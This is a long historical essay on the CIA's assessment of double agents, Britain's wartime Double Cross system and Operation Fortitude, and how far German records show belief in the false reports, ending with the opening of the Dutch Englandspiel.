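An agent talking to the CIA also had good reason to claim that he had served the communists out of fear, not conviction. The CIA allowed for some exaggeration, and it suspected its own officers of bias too. The officers listed pleasure in secrecy as a motive for helping the CIA nearly twice as often as for helping the adversary, though a man who enjoys secrecy presumably enjoys it on both sides. The CIA attributed the difference to officers finding the trait reassuring in a man helping the CIA and threatening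 in a man helping the adversary.

The CIA also did not compare willing double agents with ordinary agents, or with case officers, who also need to be quick, sociable and comfortable with secrets. Many of the willing agents were translators, journalists or teachers, perhaps because the adversary wanted to recruit such people. In the CIA's cases, the adversary most often wanted to learn about émigrés, and people in these jobs could move easily among them.

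The profile could even make a hostile agent harder to catch. The CIA told officers who found an agent untrustworthy to consider whether he was loyal to the adversary or merely selfish. Loyalty to the adversary would end or transform the case, while selfishness was a normal part of the work. An officer who expects his agent to lie out of vanity could mistake lies told on the KGB's orders for more of the same.

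### How far to trust the rules

Many of the rules are sensible, but neither text contains a comparison that would show whether they work. Such a comparison would have to include cases in which officers broke the rules and candidates whom the CIA turned away. The CIA claimed a "high correlation" between a sound assessment of an agent and a sound operation, but gave no figures. An officer may also find it easier to write a good assessment when the case is going well.

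The CIA's figures on how cases began have a more serious flaw, because they count a provocateur whom nobody has exposed as a volunteer. More than half of the cases began with a volunteer and about a fifth with an agent who had been caught and doubled, while provocation was the rarest origin. Volunteers had also proved the most rewarding, but an unexposed provocateur would look rewarding too if his controllers were generous. The files therefore can't show that provocation was rare, only that the CIA had rarely detected it. Orleans's *Beautiful in Another Context* describes the agency's troubled experience with hostile double agents in the 1980s, including a man whom the KGB sent to it in 1987 and whom it accepted as a source. The KGB had its own training manual about Western double agents, which The Daily Beast's *From Russia’s Secret Espionage Archives* describes.

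A service may also have reasons to present its cases as successes. Wiswesser (2026), a former senior CIA operations officer, described the Russian version in a column for The Cipher Brief. Russian officers call their double-agent cases "operational games". According to passages of the column reproduced in Briefly's *The Kremlin Files*, these cases supply statistics and success stories to the services' political overseers and ultimately to Putin. A service can send out its own man, later announce that it has exposed a foreign recruitment, and claim to have caught a spy in a case it set up itself.

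Wiswesser maintains that American services don't misrepresent their cases to their government in this way. He is comparing his former employer with its main rival, so his word can't settle the matter. The CIA's guide also shows how an honest service can mislead itself. The CIA measured its double agents' output by counting how many topics on an intelligence list each had reported on. The totals ran from 5 to 18, with an average of 10. An agent whom the KGB still controlled could have scored as high as any other.

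## The British Double Cross system in MI5's records

MI5 learned by trial and error many of the rules that the CIA put in its guide some fifteen years later. MI5's records cover individual cases from capture to the end of the war. The file on one agent, SNOW, ran to thirty-five volumes, and GARBO's ran to more than fifty. Masterman drew on such files for his best-known claim, that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country."

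He limited the claim more than people who quote it usually do. It covers only spies, and only the period from the fall of France in June 1940 to the return of British armies there in 1944. The Germans could still learn about Britain from aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages, prisoners, newspapers and neutral embassies.

### From landing to first message

More than twenty-five German agents landed in Britain between September and November 1940, mostly by parachute or small boat. They usually carried about £200 each, enough for a month or two, because the Abwehr expected an invasion to follow. Most also had a radio, though Masterman thought almost none of them could have made contact without British technical help.

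Interrogators at Camp 020 wanted a prisoner's life story from his earliest years. A long account gave a liar more chances to make a mistake, and it usually mentioned people in German intelligence whom MI5 already knew about. Earlier prisoners had also described their training and cover stories, which made it easier to catch later prisoners lying.

MI5 then had to decide whether to use him, and Masterman lists four conditions. MI5 had to have caught the man almost as soon as he landed, before he could contact Germany. The only witnesses to the capture had to be a few trustworthy people, since gossip or a newspaper report might reach the enemy. The man had to believe he could save his life by working for the British. Finally, MI5 had to understand his code well enough to send convincing messages.

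Few cases met all four. The parachutist with the James Rymer papers broke his ankle on landing, attracted a lot of attention and was defiant. The British executed him in August 1941, and Karel Richter that December. Masterman says MI5 opposed executions whenever it had an alternative, because it could go on consulting a live spy. But he also thought some spies had to die, partly to reassure the public and partly because even the Abwehr would have found it odd if all its agents had landed safely.

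If MI5 used a man, it had to start quickly, because weeks of silence would look suspicious. But he might still be hiding a prearranged warning signal. MI5 usually took the risk once it had the main lines of his story. It changed small details in his messages, such as the dating and wording, to disrupt any hidden signal. Sometimes it sent one message and then faked a radio breakdown to gain time to question him further. If he wrote letters in secret ink, MI5 could backdate the first one.

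Changing the wording protects against a warning that the agent adds, but not against his leaving out a security check, and it could even delete a check he included. MI5 thought something had gone wrong with WEASEL, a Belgian doctor who seemed a promising recruit in May 1942. The Germans never answered his secret letters, probably because he had warned them.

A working radio agent might need a case officer, a radio operator, two guards, a housekeeper and an officer with a car. The case officer tried to live the agent's imaginary life along with him. If the agent had told Hamburg three weeks earlier that he had only £20 left, the case officer had to remember that the agent should now be begging for money. When the Germans asked about factories in Wolverhampton, the agent went to look at them if he could, and otherwise MI5 sent a substitute. Whoever went took the same precautions as a real spy,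 so he learned about as much as a real spy would have.

### The board and the committee

MI5 could not decide by itself what to tell the Germans. If it had given them the location of an aircraft factory and they had bombed it the following week, the Air Ministry would probably have stopped helping. So every message needed written approval from someone with authority over its subject before it was sent.

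That authority came from the W Board, which began work in September 1940. Its members were the directors of intelligence for the navy, army and air force, the head of MI6 and the head of the MI5 division that ran the agents. Sir Findlater Stewart, a senior civil servant, joined in early 1941 to approve information about civilian matters. The board was too senior for daily business and left it to the Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. The committee met weekly from 2 January 1941 to 10 May 1945.

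Officers from the services and the home defence authorities sat on the committee with MI5 and MI6 and weighed what each proposed message would gain against what it would give away. They also compared the agents' reports. If two agents contradicted each other about something the Germans could check, the Germans might drop one or both, but reports that matched too closely would also look suspicious.

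Nobody ever settled whether the W Board or MI5 was in charge of the agents. Members of the W Board believed that they ran the agents through the committee, while MI5 regarded the committee as a way of getting its messages approved. Masterman admits that the arrangement was unsound on paper but says it worked because nobody pressed the point. The committee voted only once in 226 meetings, and that was because MI5's representatives disagreed.

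### SNOW's uncertain loyalty

The system began with SNOW, the codename of Arthur Owens, a Welsh-born electrical engineer who travelled to Germany on business and brought back technical information for the Admiralty. MI6 took him on in 1936. Later that year the British intercepted a letter from him to a Hamburg address that they knew German intelligence used. He confessed in December and said he had joined the Germans to penetrate their service for Britain. Masterman still wasn't sure in 1945 how much of this was true. Until the war, SNOW was in practice a German spy whom the authorities watched imperfectly and left alone.

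According to Masterman, SNOW telephoned the police on 4 September 1939, the day after Britain declared war, and an inspector met him with a detention order. HistoryNet puts the arrest a week before the war and says his wife had denounced him. In both accounts, he was soon transmitting to Hamburg from a prison cell. His first message asked for a meeting in Holland. By the end of the year, his trips to the Continent had helped MI5 identify at least three other German agents.

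His Hamburg controller, Major Ritter, then proposed a meeting on a trawler in the North Sea, where SNOW was to hand over a new recruit for training. MI5 supplied the trawler and the recruit, a reformed thief and confidence trickster code-named BISCUIT. On the way to the port in May 1940, BISCUIT decided that SNOW was really working for Germany. SNOW seems to have thought the same of BISCUIT, so he did all he could to sound loyal to the Germans, which made BISCUIT more certain. Two days before the planned meeting, an aircraft circled the boat and gave the agreed signal. BISCUIT had the crew put out the lights and head for home, with SNOW under guard in the cabin. SNOW was carrying documents about MI5 that he should not have had. A business associate had given them to him, hoping to sell them to the Germans.

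MI5 gave SNOW the benefit of the doubt and let him meet Ritter in Lisbon in early 1941. It also sent CELERY, who had served in air intelligence in the previous war and had once trailed SNOW on his own initiative, believing him to be a German spy. SNOW came back saying that Ritter had accused him of working for the British and that he had admitted everything. But the Germans had given SNOW £10,000. They had also taken CELERY to Hamburg, questioned him severely and then shown him round the city. CELERY said SNOW never warned him of any danger, while SNOW insisted he had.

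Masterman thought SNOW had most likely invented the confession because his position had become too complicated for him. Ritter may instead have learned the truth and kept it to himself, since Abwehr officers would go to great lengths to protect an agent on whom their own standing depended. Either explanation would account for why the Germans went on trusting TATE for four more years. SNOW's organisation had sent TATE money, so a headquarters that knew about SNOW should have distrusted TATE too.

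Without waiting to find out, MI5 used SNOW's transmitter to tell the Germans that his health and nerve had collapsed. It closed his case along with those of CELERY, BISCUIT and CHARLIE, a photographer who had worked with him. SNOW spent a long time in detention and never changed his story. MI5 had depended heavily on a man whose confession, true or false, could have destroyed its whole network. Afterwards it tried to keep its agents apart, but the Germans often made that impossible because they liked to use one agent to pay another.

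### Why so few spies escaped

SNOW's most lasting contribution was probably his code. The radio operator in charge of his case began listening to Hamburg's other traffic and found that Hamburg was also in touch with a ship off Norway. Several other Abwehr codes were based on the form of SNOW's code, and knowing it helped the British break more messages.

Andrew calls the support of the codebreakers at Bletchley Park indispensable. They issued decrypted Abwehr messages in a series called ISOS, part of the intelligence from broken enemy ciphers known generally as ULTRA. Codebreaking was still secret when Masterman published his book, so he doesn't name the "secret sources" that let MI5 follow its agents' reports to Berlin. The decrypts also gave MI5 warning of new spies. Before Eddie Chapman landed in December 1942, MI5 knew about his training, his two identity cards and his false teeth. The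 Germans had mentioned his dental repairs by radio after he hurt himself practising parachute jumps.

The Abwehr's habit of giving its agents a contact in England also helped MI5. When SUMMER needed shelter and money, Hamburg told SNOW to help him. TATE received the address of RAINBOW, another double agent, for emergencies. To prove his good faith to the British, TRICYCLE named the man he believed to be Germany's best and most secret agent in the country. The man was GIRAFFE, a Czech whom MI5 was already running.

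MI5 was slow to believe that it had caught nearly everyone. A recruit from New Orleans reported that the Germans had told him to order late breakfasts at a London hotel and wait for a stranger to approach him, which suggested that somebody else was at large. Masterman found one probable exception among the parachutists, a man called Ter Braak, who took lodgings in Cambridge in November 1940. He seems never to have made contact with Germany, and he killed himself when his money ran out. His body was found in an air-raid shelter the following April, with an identity card containing five gross errors. Until the committee's members were sure that almost no spies remained at large, they held back false reports that an undiscovered spy might have contradicted. Masterman later thought they had been too cautious.

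Andrew counts 120 turned agents, the first of them SNOW. MI5's *World War II* uses German records captured at the end of the war, which list about 115 further agents targeted against Britain, and reports that MI5 uncovered almost all of them. The two figures measure different things, because MI5 ran some people whom the Germans recruited only after the British had encouraged them. MI5 ran far fewer than 120 agents at once. Masterman names about forty by the end of 1942, many of whom lasted only a few months. MI5 had about five case officers, and Masterman thought none of them should handle more than two major cases.

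### TATE's long career

TATE's first problem was a lack of money, because the Germans had expected to reach England soon after him and had not given him much. After several failed meetings, Hamburg told him to wait at the end of the number 11 bus route at Victoria for a Japanese man carrying *The Times*. TATE replied that the number 11 no longer ended there and suggested the number 16. The police photographed the meeting and identified the courier as an assistant naval attaché at the Japanese embassy, who handed over £200 inside the newspaper. Masterman thought these difficulties probably made TATE more convincing, because a real spy would have had them too.

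MI5 then convinced the Germans that TATE, an agent they trusted, had enough cash to support other agents. TRICYCLE told the Germans that a theatrical agent in London wanted to move his savings to America. The Germans paid TRICYCLE in dollars and told TATE to collect £20,000 from the man in return. TATE reported that he had received it, although no money had changed hands in London.

But with £20,000 TATE could travel, so he had no excuse for not answering awkward questions. MI5 gave him an imaginary job on a farm, which explained why he hadn't been called up and left him only occasional weekends for spying. It also invented a friend for the farmer's daughter, a young woman who worked in a ministry's cipher department and was later lent to the Americans. If the committee wanted TATE to know something, she could tell him.

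When TATE was ill, an MI5 operator learned to imitate his way of sending Morse. MI5 never let TATE transmit again, though he still helped draft the messages. He eventually lived fairly freely and worked as a photographer. The Germans naturalised him by radio so they could award him the Iron Cross. In July 1945, MI5 had to dissuade him from voting in the British general election. According to Masterman, TATE's messages about minefields in spring 1945 helped close 3,600 square miles of sea to German submarines.

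### From catching spies to deceiving commanders

At first the agents were mainly useful for catching spies and studying the Abwehr. Many of the deceptions the Twenty Committee attempted in 1941 failed or proved impractical. It had a dummy ammunition dump built, and TATE reported it to the Germans, but nobody bombed it. MI5 had more success that November, when it faked an act of sabotage to restore the reputation of two Norwegian agents, MUTT and JEFF. Its officers woke two elderly fire guards at a food store in Wealdstone, lured them away and planted an incendiary bomb. A local policeman nearly arrested the officers.

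The larger deceptions failed mainly because nobody told the committee what the Germans should be led to believe. The Chiefs of Staff had appointed a controlling officer for deception in October 1941, but the W Board decided not to tell him that double agents existed. In early 1942 the army's Home Forces command asked whether it would be better to abandon the agents and let the Germans build a new network. The position improved in June, when Colonel Bevan became controlling officer, and he later joined the committee. MI5 decided which agents could plausibly tell the stories he chose.

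Their first big test was the Allied landing in North Africa in November 1942. Nine agents passed the Germans hints of attacks on Norway and northern France. The landing took the Germans completely by surprise, but Masterman gave his agents little of the credit. The Germans had convinced themselves that the Allies lacked the ships for so large an operation, and they expected a smaller one at Dakar. Masterman thought the real success was that nobody had given away the true target.

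The agents' survival mattered more for the future. Agents who supported a false invasion story usually kept the Germans' trust, although MI5 had assumed they would lose it. DRAGONFLY, for instance, had told the Germans that soldiers on the south coast expected a large raid on France. A spy loyal to Germany would have heard the same talk and made the same mistake, so the false report was weak evidence against DRAGONFLY. A cover plan with real troop movements and dummy landing craft therefore protected the agents as well as deceiving the enemy.

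Waiting for the invasion of France was still a strain. Masterman recalled "gnawing anxiety" during 1943 that one exposed agent would bring down the others before the committee could use them. He doubted the system would have survived if the invasion had been delayed until the end of 1944.

### GARBO and Fortitude

Juan Pujol had built much of his deception before MI5 took him on. MI5's *Agent GARBO* says he approached the British three times in 1941 without success. He persuaded German intelligence in Madrid that he was going to London on official business, but went only as far as Lisbon. For nine months he wrote reports as if from England, using a guidebook, a map and an old railway timetable. He could not convert pence into shillings, and he told his controller that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine.

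In early 1942, decrypted messages showed the Germans preparing to attack a large convoy on its way from Liverpool to Malta. The British later discovered that Pujol had made up the convoy. They brought him to London in April and paired him with a Spanish-speaking case officer, Tomás Harris.

By 1944 the two men had invented 27 subagents by Harris's count, or 28 by Andrew's. They had also written 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each, with the secret text hidden behind an innocent one. The volume was deliberate. According to the official history of British wartime intelligence, which MI5 cites, the Germans in Spain had so much material from GARBO that they stopped trying to send anyone else.

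Controllers can place an imaginary subagent wherever they need him and remove him when he becomes inconvenient. GARBO's imaginary subagent in Liverpool would have been bound to see the ships gathering for North Africa, so MI5 had him fall ill and die. MI5 placed an obituary in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to the widow. Another subagent was a soldier in the 9th Armoured Division. The Germans took a keen interest in the division until January 1944, when MI5 learned that it had no part in the coming deception and gradually dropped it from the reports.

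GARBO also gained credibility by sending the Germans true information. Before the North African landing, his subagent on the Clyde reported a convoy painted in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landing, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans apologised for the delay and called his latest reports magnificent. They credited him as they would a source who had revealed something damaging, although the report did the Allies no harm.

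Operation Fortitude, the deception plan for the invasion of France, was meant to make the Germans expect the main landing in the Pas de Calais, even after troops had landed in Normandy. The Allies invented the First US Army Group, with eleven non-existent divisions in Kent and Essex under General George Patton. The agents seldom stated a plan outright. They reported a badge, a troop movement or a camp, and left German staff officers to infer the plan. Masterman thought a seaman with facts about a convoy was more useful for this than a spy who dined with cabinet ministers.

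GARBO had used radio since August 1943, and his network exchanged more than 500 messages with the Germans in Madrid between January 1944 and D-Day. On 5 June he told them to stand by at three the next morning, when he would report that troops in a camp at Southampton had received embarkation kit, including vomit bags, and were about to leave. The warning would be true, but too late to do much harm. The German operator missed the appointment, and GARBO sent Madrid an angry complaint about the negligence. According to MI5, the missed appointment made him look even more reliable.

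On 9 June he sent a long message for the German High Command. He said he had met his agents that day and that Patton's army group had not moved from south-east England, so the Normandy landings were a diversion to help a coming assault on the Pas de Calais. MI5 says the Germans believed him and kept two armoured and nineteen infantry divisions near Calais through July and August, though only German records can show how much he influenced that decision. On 29 July the Germans told him he had won the Iron Cross.

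Later in 1944 the British feared that someone was about to expose Pujol, and he went into hiding. His senior subagent, an imaginary Venezuelan in Glasgow, nominally took over the network. For the last months of the war, MI5 officers sent German intelligence messages in English from a transmitter in their own office building, without needing a double agent.

### The conditions behind the success

Masterman attributed much of this to circumstances he did not expect Britain to have again. The most important was isolation. In early 1940 a German could still visit England from the Low Countries on business. One man who later worked for MI5 had come that way to discuss the sale of a patent bandage. After June, the only lawful ways in were through Sweden or Portugal, and MI5 could examine everyone who used them. Masterman also acknowledged the "secret sources" and the poor quality of parts of the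 Abwehr.

MI5 filled the messages of SCRUFFY, a Belgian seaman, with obvious blunders so that the Germans would recognise him as a controlled agent and conclude that any less clumsy agent must be genuine. The Germans went on believing him, and MI5 had to drop the case.

Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios*, a sceptical study of wartime transmissions, asks why the Twenty Committee let GARBO send so much by radio when any competent interception service would have found the transmitter and arrested the operator. A more careful enemy might have taken GARBO's freedom as evidence that the British controlled him.

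Masterman lists these advantages in his opening chapter but leaves out the wartime power to detain people, though many of his cases depended on it. The British could lock up SNOW on the word of an official, hold JEFF in a camp while the Germans thought he was an interpreter, and offer a captured parachutist a choice between co-operation and death. Masterman still recommended double agents as the surest weapon of counterespionage in peacetime. But in peacetime spies could again come and go among ordinary travellers, and MI5 would find it much harder to hold one in secret for a week while it decided what he should say.

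## What German records show about belief in the false reports

On 7 June 1944, the day after the Normandy landings, Karl Kühlenthal of the Abwehr in Madrid thanked GARBO for recent work that he said had allowed the German command to be "completely forewarned and prepared", according to Google Arts & Culture's *Operation Bodyguard*. But the landings had surprised the command. Walter Warlimont, deputy head of operations at the German supreme headquarters, later admitted that its leaders had "not the slightest idea" of what was coming, as HistoryNet reports, and on 6 June they took until the afternoon to release their armoured reserves. Kühlenthal's praise shows only that he was pleased with GARBO, so historians need his superiors' papers to find out whether they believed GARBO and whether they held troops back because of him.

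### The German papers

The best evidence comes from the war diaries that German headquarters kept at the time, often with the times of telephone calls and orders. The US Navy's Naval History Division, in its edition of the *War Diary of the German Naval Staff* (1958), valued the navy's diaries because they summarised day by day what the staff knew and what it decided as a result. MI5's files seldom record such decisions. The German diarists also didn't know that the British controlled the agents, so they had no reason to exaggerate or hide an agent's influence.

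German officers' postwar accounts are less reliable. Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the commander in the west, recalled trying by every means to strengthen Normandy from about the beginning of 1944. General Horst von Buttlar, of the high command's operations staff, replied that Rundstedt had acted late and only because Hitler insisted. The high command's diary supports Buttlar. On 4 May Rundstedt's headquarters reported that it couldn't reinforce Normandy as ordered.

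Both versions appear in *The Campaign in North-West Europe* (1951), a preliminary study by the Historical Section at Canadian Army Headquarters. Most papers from German divisions and smaller units were in Russian hands, and the section found few of them. It never found the high command's operations diary for the second quarter of 1943.

The British knew much less about TATE's standing with the Germans than about GARBO's, because Hamburg passed TATE's reports to Berlin by a secure landline that the British couldn't intercept. In October 1943 the head of MI5's double-agent section was worried because the Germans had sent TATE only fourteen messages in six months. In December the Twenty Committee considered that the Germans might have seen through him, and it didn't judge him safe again until April.

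### Hesketh's comparison

Roger Hesketh, the main architect of Fortitude, compared the two sides' papers item by item. At Eisenhower's headquarters he had run the section that leaked parts of the plan through controlled agents. He wrote his study between 1945 and 1948, but it was not published until 2000, thirteen years after his death. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* describes an appendix in which Hesketh listed most of what the agents had reported about Allied units in south-east England and showed how German intelligence reports reflected it.

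The method works best on invented divisions, because the Germans could only have learned of them from the deceivers. If they marked a real division near Dover on their maps after an agent reported it, they might have learned of it from a prisoner or an intercepted signal. Even with an invented division, it is hard to tell which deception informed them, because the Allies also used false radio traffic and dummy landing craft. Coldspur thinks the Germans relied almost entirely on the agents, partly because they couldn't fly proper reconnaissance across the Channel. On 6 June, Field Marshal Erwin Rommel's headquarters, which commanded the armies in northern France under Rundstedt, complained that, lacking air reconnaissance, it could form no firm view of the enemy's position.

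A match shows that a report reached German intelligence, but not that a general moved a division because of it. The historian David Kenyon, whom Coldspur quotes, similarly objects that the Abwehr might believe a report that the high command ignored. Hesketh was also judging his own work, though he didn't boast about it. He was astonished that men in such responsible positions had been misled "on such slender evidence".

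One German paper partly answers Kenyon. On 6 June Foreign Armies West, the German army's intelligence section for the western Allies, estimated that an American army group of about 25 large formations around the Thames had not yet gone into action. It counted another ten or twelve in central England and Scotland. It concluded that the Allies were probably planning a second large operation, perhaps near the narrowest part of the Channel, and thought statements by Churchill and Eisenhower supported this. The army group was the one the Allies had invented for Patton, and it was already in the German army's assessment three days before GARBO sent his long message.

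### GARBO's message of 9 June

GARBO began transmitting just after midnight and took two hours and two minutes. Kühlenthal's office in Madrid reduced the message to a paragraph for Berlin. The British intercepted that summary, and Kelly explains it line by line in *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler*. The summary kept GARBO's argument that the landings were a diversion, but named the Pas de Calais only as a possible target, where nearby airfields could support an attack. It also repeated his claim that there had been 75 divisions in England before the invasion. The office addressed the summary to someone code-named HEROLD, probably General Alfred Jodl, the high command's chief of operations.

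Kelly concludes that the Germans kept troops near Calais as a result, but the timing suggests that the explanation is more complicated. The German Fifteenth Army defended the coast north of the Seine, including Calais, while the Seventh Army held Normandy. The table combines the Fifteenth Army's war diary with the time of the British intercept, converted to German time.

| Time on 9 June | Event |
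|---|---|
| Just after midnight | GARBO begins his message to Madrid |
| 06:40 | Rommel's headquarters warns the Fifteenth Army that it may lose three divisions |
| 08:55 | The Fifteenth Army begins to receive an alert, "Threatening Danger" |
| 12:30 or 12:50 (the published intercept has both) | Madrid radios GARBO's message to Berlin |
| 12:55 | Rommel's headquarters says the high command has definite information of a landing in Belgium the next morning |
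| Later that day | The Fifteenth Army goes on the highest alert |

GARBO's message can't have caused the first alert unless Madrid also used a faster route. It probably didn't prompt the warning about Belgium either, since Madrid's summary mentioned neither Belgium nor a date. The Germans were already nervous about that coast. In *Nazis thought D-Day landings were a feint*, Ward quotes an intercepted order for the night of 7–8 June that warned of landings along the entire coast and a thrust towards Belgium.

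The message may still have helped to keep the divisions where they were. Over the next two days the Fifteenth Army heard nothing more about losing them, and on 11 June it learned that it would receive reinforcements. Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South* goes further and claims that Rundstedt cited GARBO's reports in his accounts of meetings with Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the high command. If he did, the reports reached the most senior German commanders, but he may have cited them because they agreed with what he already thought.

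### How much Fortitude changed

The Fifteenth Army was already at Calais, so the question is why so much of it stayed. Popular accounts sometimes wrongly say that the false reports drew troops there. The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*, for example, says the high command diverted 22 divisions to Calais because of GARBO. MI5's claim that the Germans kept divisions near Calais is more plausible.

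That effect is hard to measure too. In *Operation FORTITUDE (D-Day Deception)*, a forum post recommending a sceptical article by Craig Bickell, Tidewater asks whether success would mean that no German units moved, that fewer moved, or that they moved later. Some units certainly did move. Two battalions of a Fifteenth Army division crossed the Seine on the first night, and an SS armoured division in the Toulouse area soon had orders to head north.

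German commanders had expected an attack near Calais before Fortitude existed. In October 1943 Hans von Salmuth, commander of the Fifteenth Army, wrote to Jodl that the long-range weapons Germany was installing in his army's area would force the British to invade there. The Allies didn't approve their overall deception plan until January 1944. On 22 May Rundstedt still saw the main danger between the Scheldt and Normandy. On 5 June Rommel's headquarters took the bombing of coastal defences between Dunkirk and Dieppe as confirmation of its earlier assumption.

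The commanders may also have had their own reasons to overestimate the Allies. Since 1942 they had been losing good troops to the eastern front, and a huge army across the Channel gave them an argument for getting some back.

Hitler, meanwhile, was worried about Normandy. In the spring of 1944 he demanded more troops for it and for Brittany, and on 6 May Jodl told Rundstedt's staff that the Allies' first objective would be the Cotentin peninsula in western Normandy. So the agents, whatever else they achieved before D-Day, hadn't fixed Hitler's attention on Calais.

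The Germans had other reasons for reinforcing Normandy slowly. In January Jodl had endorsed a plan to strip the rest of the coast of troops and send everything against the first landing. Hitler agreed, but changed his mind during the spring, largely because of Rommel, who wanted to stop the invasion on the beaches. Allied aircraft had destroyed the main bridges over the Seine between Rouen and Paris before the fighting began, and then attacked German columns on the roads. One German corps estimated that a reinforced regiment would need six hours to cross the river. The Seventh Army's commander also didn't clearly warn that he might be unable to cope.

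This helps explain why the Germans worried about Calais, but it doesn't fully explain why they kept waiting for a second invasion after the first had begun. To keep waiting, they had to believe the Allies had another army to send, and the estimate of 25 unused formations rested partly on divisions that didn't exist. General Adolf Kuntzen, whose corps held the coast on both sides of the Seine, later recalled asking on 6 June for a division from north of the river. He didn't get it, because Rommel's headquarters still expected attacks elsewhere and thought the enemy had ample forces for them.

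Some of the Germans' other reasons for expecting a second landing may also have depended on the deception. Rommel's headquarters mentioned smoke screens at Dover, and Eisenhower was keeping up a display of real and dummy shipping in the south-east.

The Historical Section at Army Headquarters judged that Allied deception and security were the main reason German intelligence failed. The records support the claim that an invented army helped keep the Fifteenth Army in place during the first critical days. But the agents probably didn't give the Germans the idea of a landing at Calais, and the evidence that GARBO's message of 9 June was decisive is weak.

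### Why the Abwehr did not expose its agents

Several German officers had doubts about their agents. Major Boeckel, who had trained the 1940 parachutists in Hamburg, indicated under interrogation after the war that Berlin distrusted TATE but that Boeckel had kept in contact with him despite the warnings. In Paris, Colonel Reile suspected that the British had turned his agent BRUTUS, a Pole named Roman Czerniawski. By December 1943 the Abwehr trusted BRUTUS again and had supplied him with a new radio, and he became the deceivers' most valuable agent after GARBO.

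Accounts of Major Ritter, SNOW's controller, contradict one another. In one version, he discovered that the British controlled his agents in Britain but kept quiet for fear of the consequences. In another, he died in 1974 still believing in SNOW and blaming CELERY. Johnny Jebsen, TRICYCLE's contact in the Abwehr, certainly knew the truth, because he was helping the British. The Germans arrested him in April 1944, and MI5 closed down TRICYCLE's network in case he talked. MI5 learned after the war that the Germans had tortured and killed him, and that he had told them nothing.

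An officer who exposed his own agent would also expose his own bad judgement. Coldspur says the Germans sent officers to the Russian front if they pursued their doubts. In his official history of British deception, Michael Howard describes Abwehr men in pleasant postings such as Lisbon and Madrid who cheated on their expenses and felt they justified their postings as long as they supplied some kind of information. According to Kenyon, Abwehr stations sent Berlin any promising scrap of information without evaluating it, to show how busy they were.

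Jebsen quoted Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of the Abwehr, as saying he didn't care if the British controlled every German agent in Britain, so long as he could tell the high command that he had agents there. Jebsen had changed sides, but another remark attributed to Canaris is consistent with his account. According to the writer Ladislas Farago, Canaris boasted in February 1944 of thirty to forty reports a day from England, many sent by radio despite elaborate British countermeasures. SOE told its operators in Europe to keep their transmissions under five minutes. Canaris presented his agents' survival as an achievement, though he might have wondered why they survived so easily.

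Career interests can't fully explain the belief, because German intelligence kept trusting the agents after the Abwehr lost its independence. Canaris lost his post early in 1944, and the SS absorbed the Abwehr that spring. The new managers had not recruited the agents and had less to lose by exposing them. Coldspur suggests that these managers lacked the time and expertise to assess reports that sounded plausible and seemed to form a pattern.

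The Germans sometimes had independent information that contradicted the false reports. In the summer of 1944, agents under British control exaggerated how many flying bombs were falling in north and west London, so that the Germans would shorten their aim. The Germans believed the agents, even though radio transmitters on some of the bombs showed that they were already falling short.

### Sources that MI5 did not control

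Masterman's claim that MI5 ran the German spy network in Britain gets little support from British radio detection. In March 1944 GARBO began imitating British Army radio procedure, as the Germans had told him to, and MI5 used this to test the Radio Security Service, which hunted for illicit transmitters. He transmitted for a total of 29 hours in a month before the service sent out detection vans, and the first report of him came from Gibraltar. Guy Liddell, a senior MI5 officer, wrote in his diary that the episode had completely shaken his confidence in the service. A real spy using the same procedure might have gone undetected for weeks.

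MI5 had better evidence from the Abwehr's decrypted messages, which mentioned no unknown agents in Britain, and later from captured German records. The one probable exception was the Cambridge parachutist Ter Braak, whom MI5 missed for months, but he apparently sent the Germans nothing they could use to check the controlled agents.

JOSEFINE was potentially more dangerous. The Abwehr received reports under that name through Stockholm, and their source turned out to be the Swedish naval attaché in London and his associates or successors. Masterman had excluded neutral embassies from his claim, so JOSEFINE doesn't strictly refute it, but a German analyst could still have compared the attaché's information with GARBO's. The British recognised the general danger and, before the invasion, took the unprecedented step of banning uncensored diplomatic mail and coded telegrams.

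The Germans may also have had a good source outside Britain on the invasion. The Historical Section wondered whether Hitler's interest in Normandy came from Cicero, a valet who photographed secret papers at the British embassy in Turkey. Its evidence was thin. Rundstedt had remarked that intelligence first raised the possibility of a landing in Normandy around the start of 1944, which fitted Cicero's dates, but Hitler never told his generals where he got the idea.

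## The Englandspiel: a captured network that London kept supplying

While German commanders relied on GARBO, a German office in The Hague was deceiving London in much the same way. From March 1942 it controlled the radio links between Britain's sabotage service, SOE, and its agents in the Netherlands, and SOE used those links to arrange the arrival of more agents. The Germans called the operation North Pole, or the *Englandspiel* ("England game").

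SOE dropped Huub Lauwers, a radio operator, and Thijs Taconis, a saboteur, near Ommen in November 1941. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, their identity cards were obvious forgeries, they wore identical clothes, and their silver coins were no longer valid. Their set didn't work until a student found a faulty switch, so Lauwers first made radio contact with London in January 1942.

Taconis's search for recruits led him to George Ridderhof, who offered a lorry to move weapons. Ridderhof was an informer for Hermann Giskes, the head of Abwehr counterespionage in the Netherlands. According to Englandspiel.eu, a website about the affair, Giskes gave Ridderhof expendable information to help him win the resistance's trust. When Ridderhof reported that London would be dropping arms, Giskes told him to go to the North Pole with his story, but the arms arrived soon afterwards.

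German direction-finders had meanwhile located Lauwers's transmitter, and police arrested him on 6 March while he was carrying three coded messages. They caught Taconis three days later. The Germans already understood the code, partly because an earlier MI6 operator had kept old messages in both plain and coded form. SOE had told Lauwers that if the enemy caught him, he could eventually transmit for them, provided he left out his security check. He agreed to transmit for the Germans after Giskes promised to keep Taconis out of a German court.

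London soon announced an important drop. Time's *Operation North Pole*, a review of Giskes's memoir, recounts that the Germans set out a triangle of lights near Steenwijk on the night of 27–28 March, half expecting to be bombed. Four containers and an agent named Nol Baatsen came down.

### Reception parties

From May 1942 SOE told the network by radio where each agent would land, and the network marked the place with lights. Two Dutch policemen who worked for the Germans usually met the parachutists, posing as resistance men and chatting with them before handcuffing them. One agent, Pieter Dourlein, handed over his pistol when they asked for it, because SOE had ordered its agents to obey the reception party.

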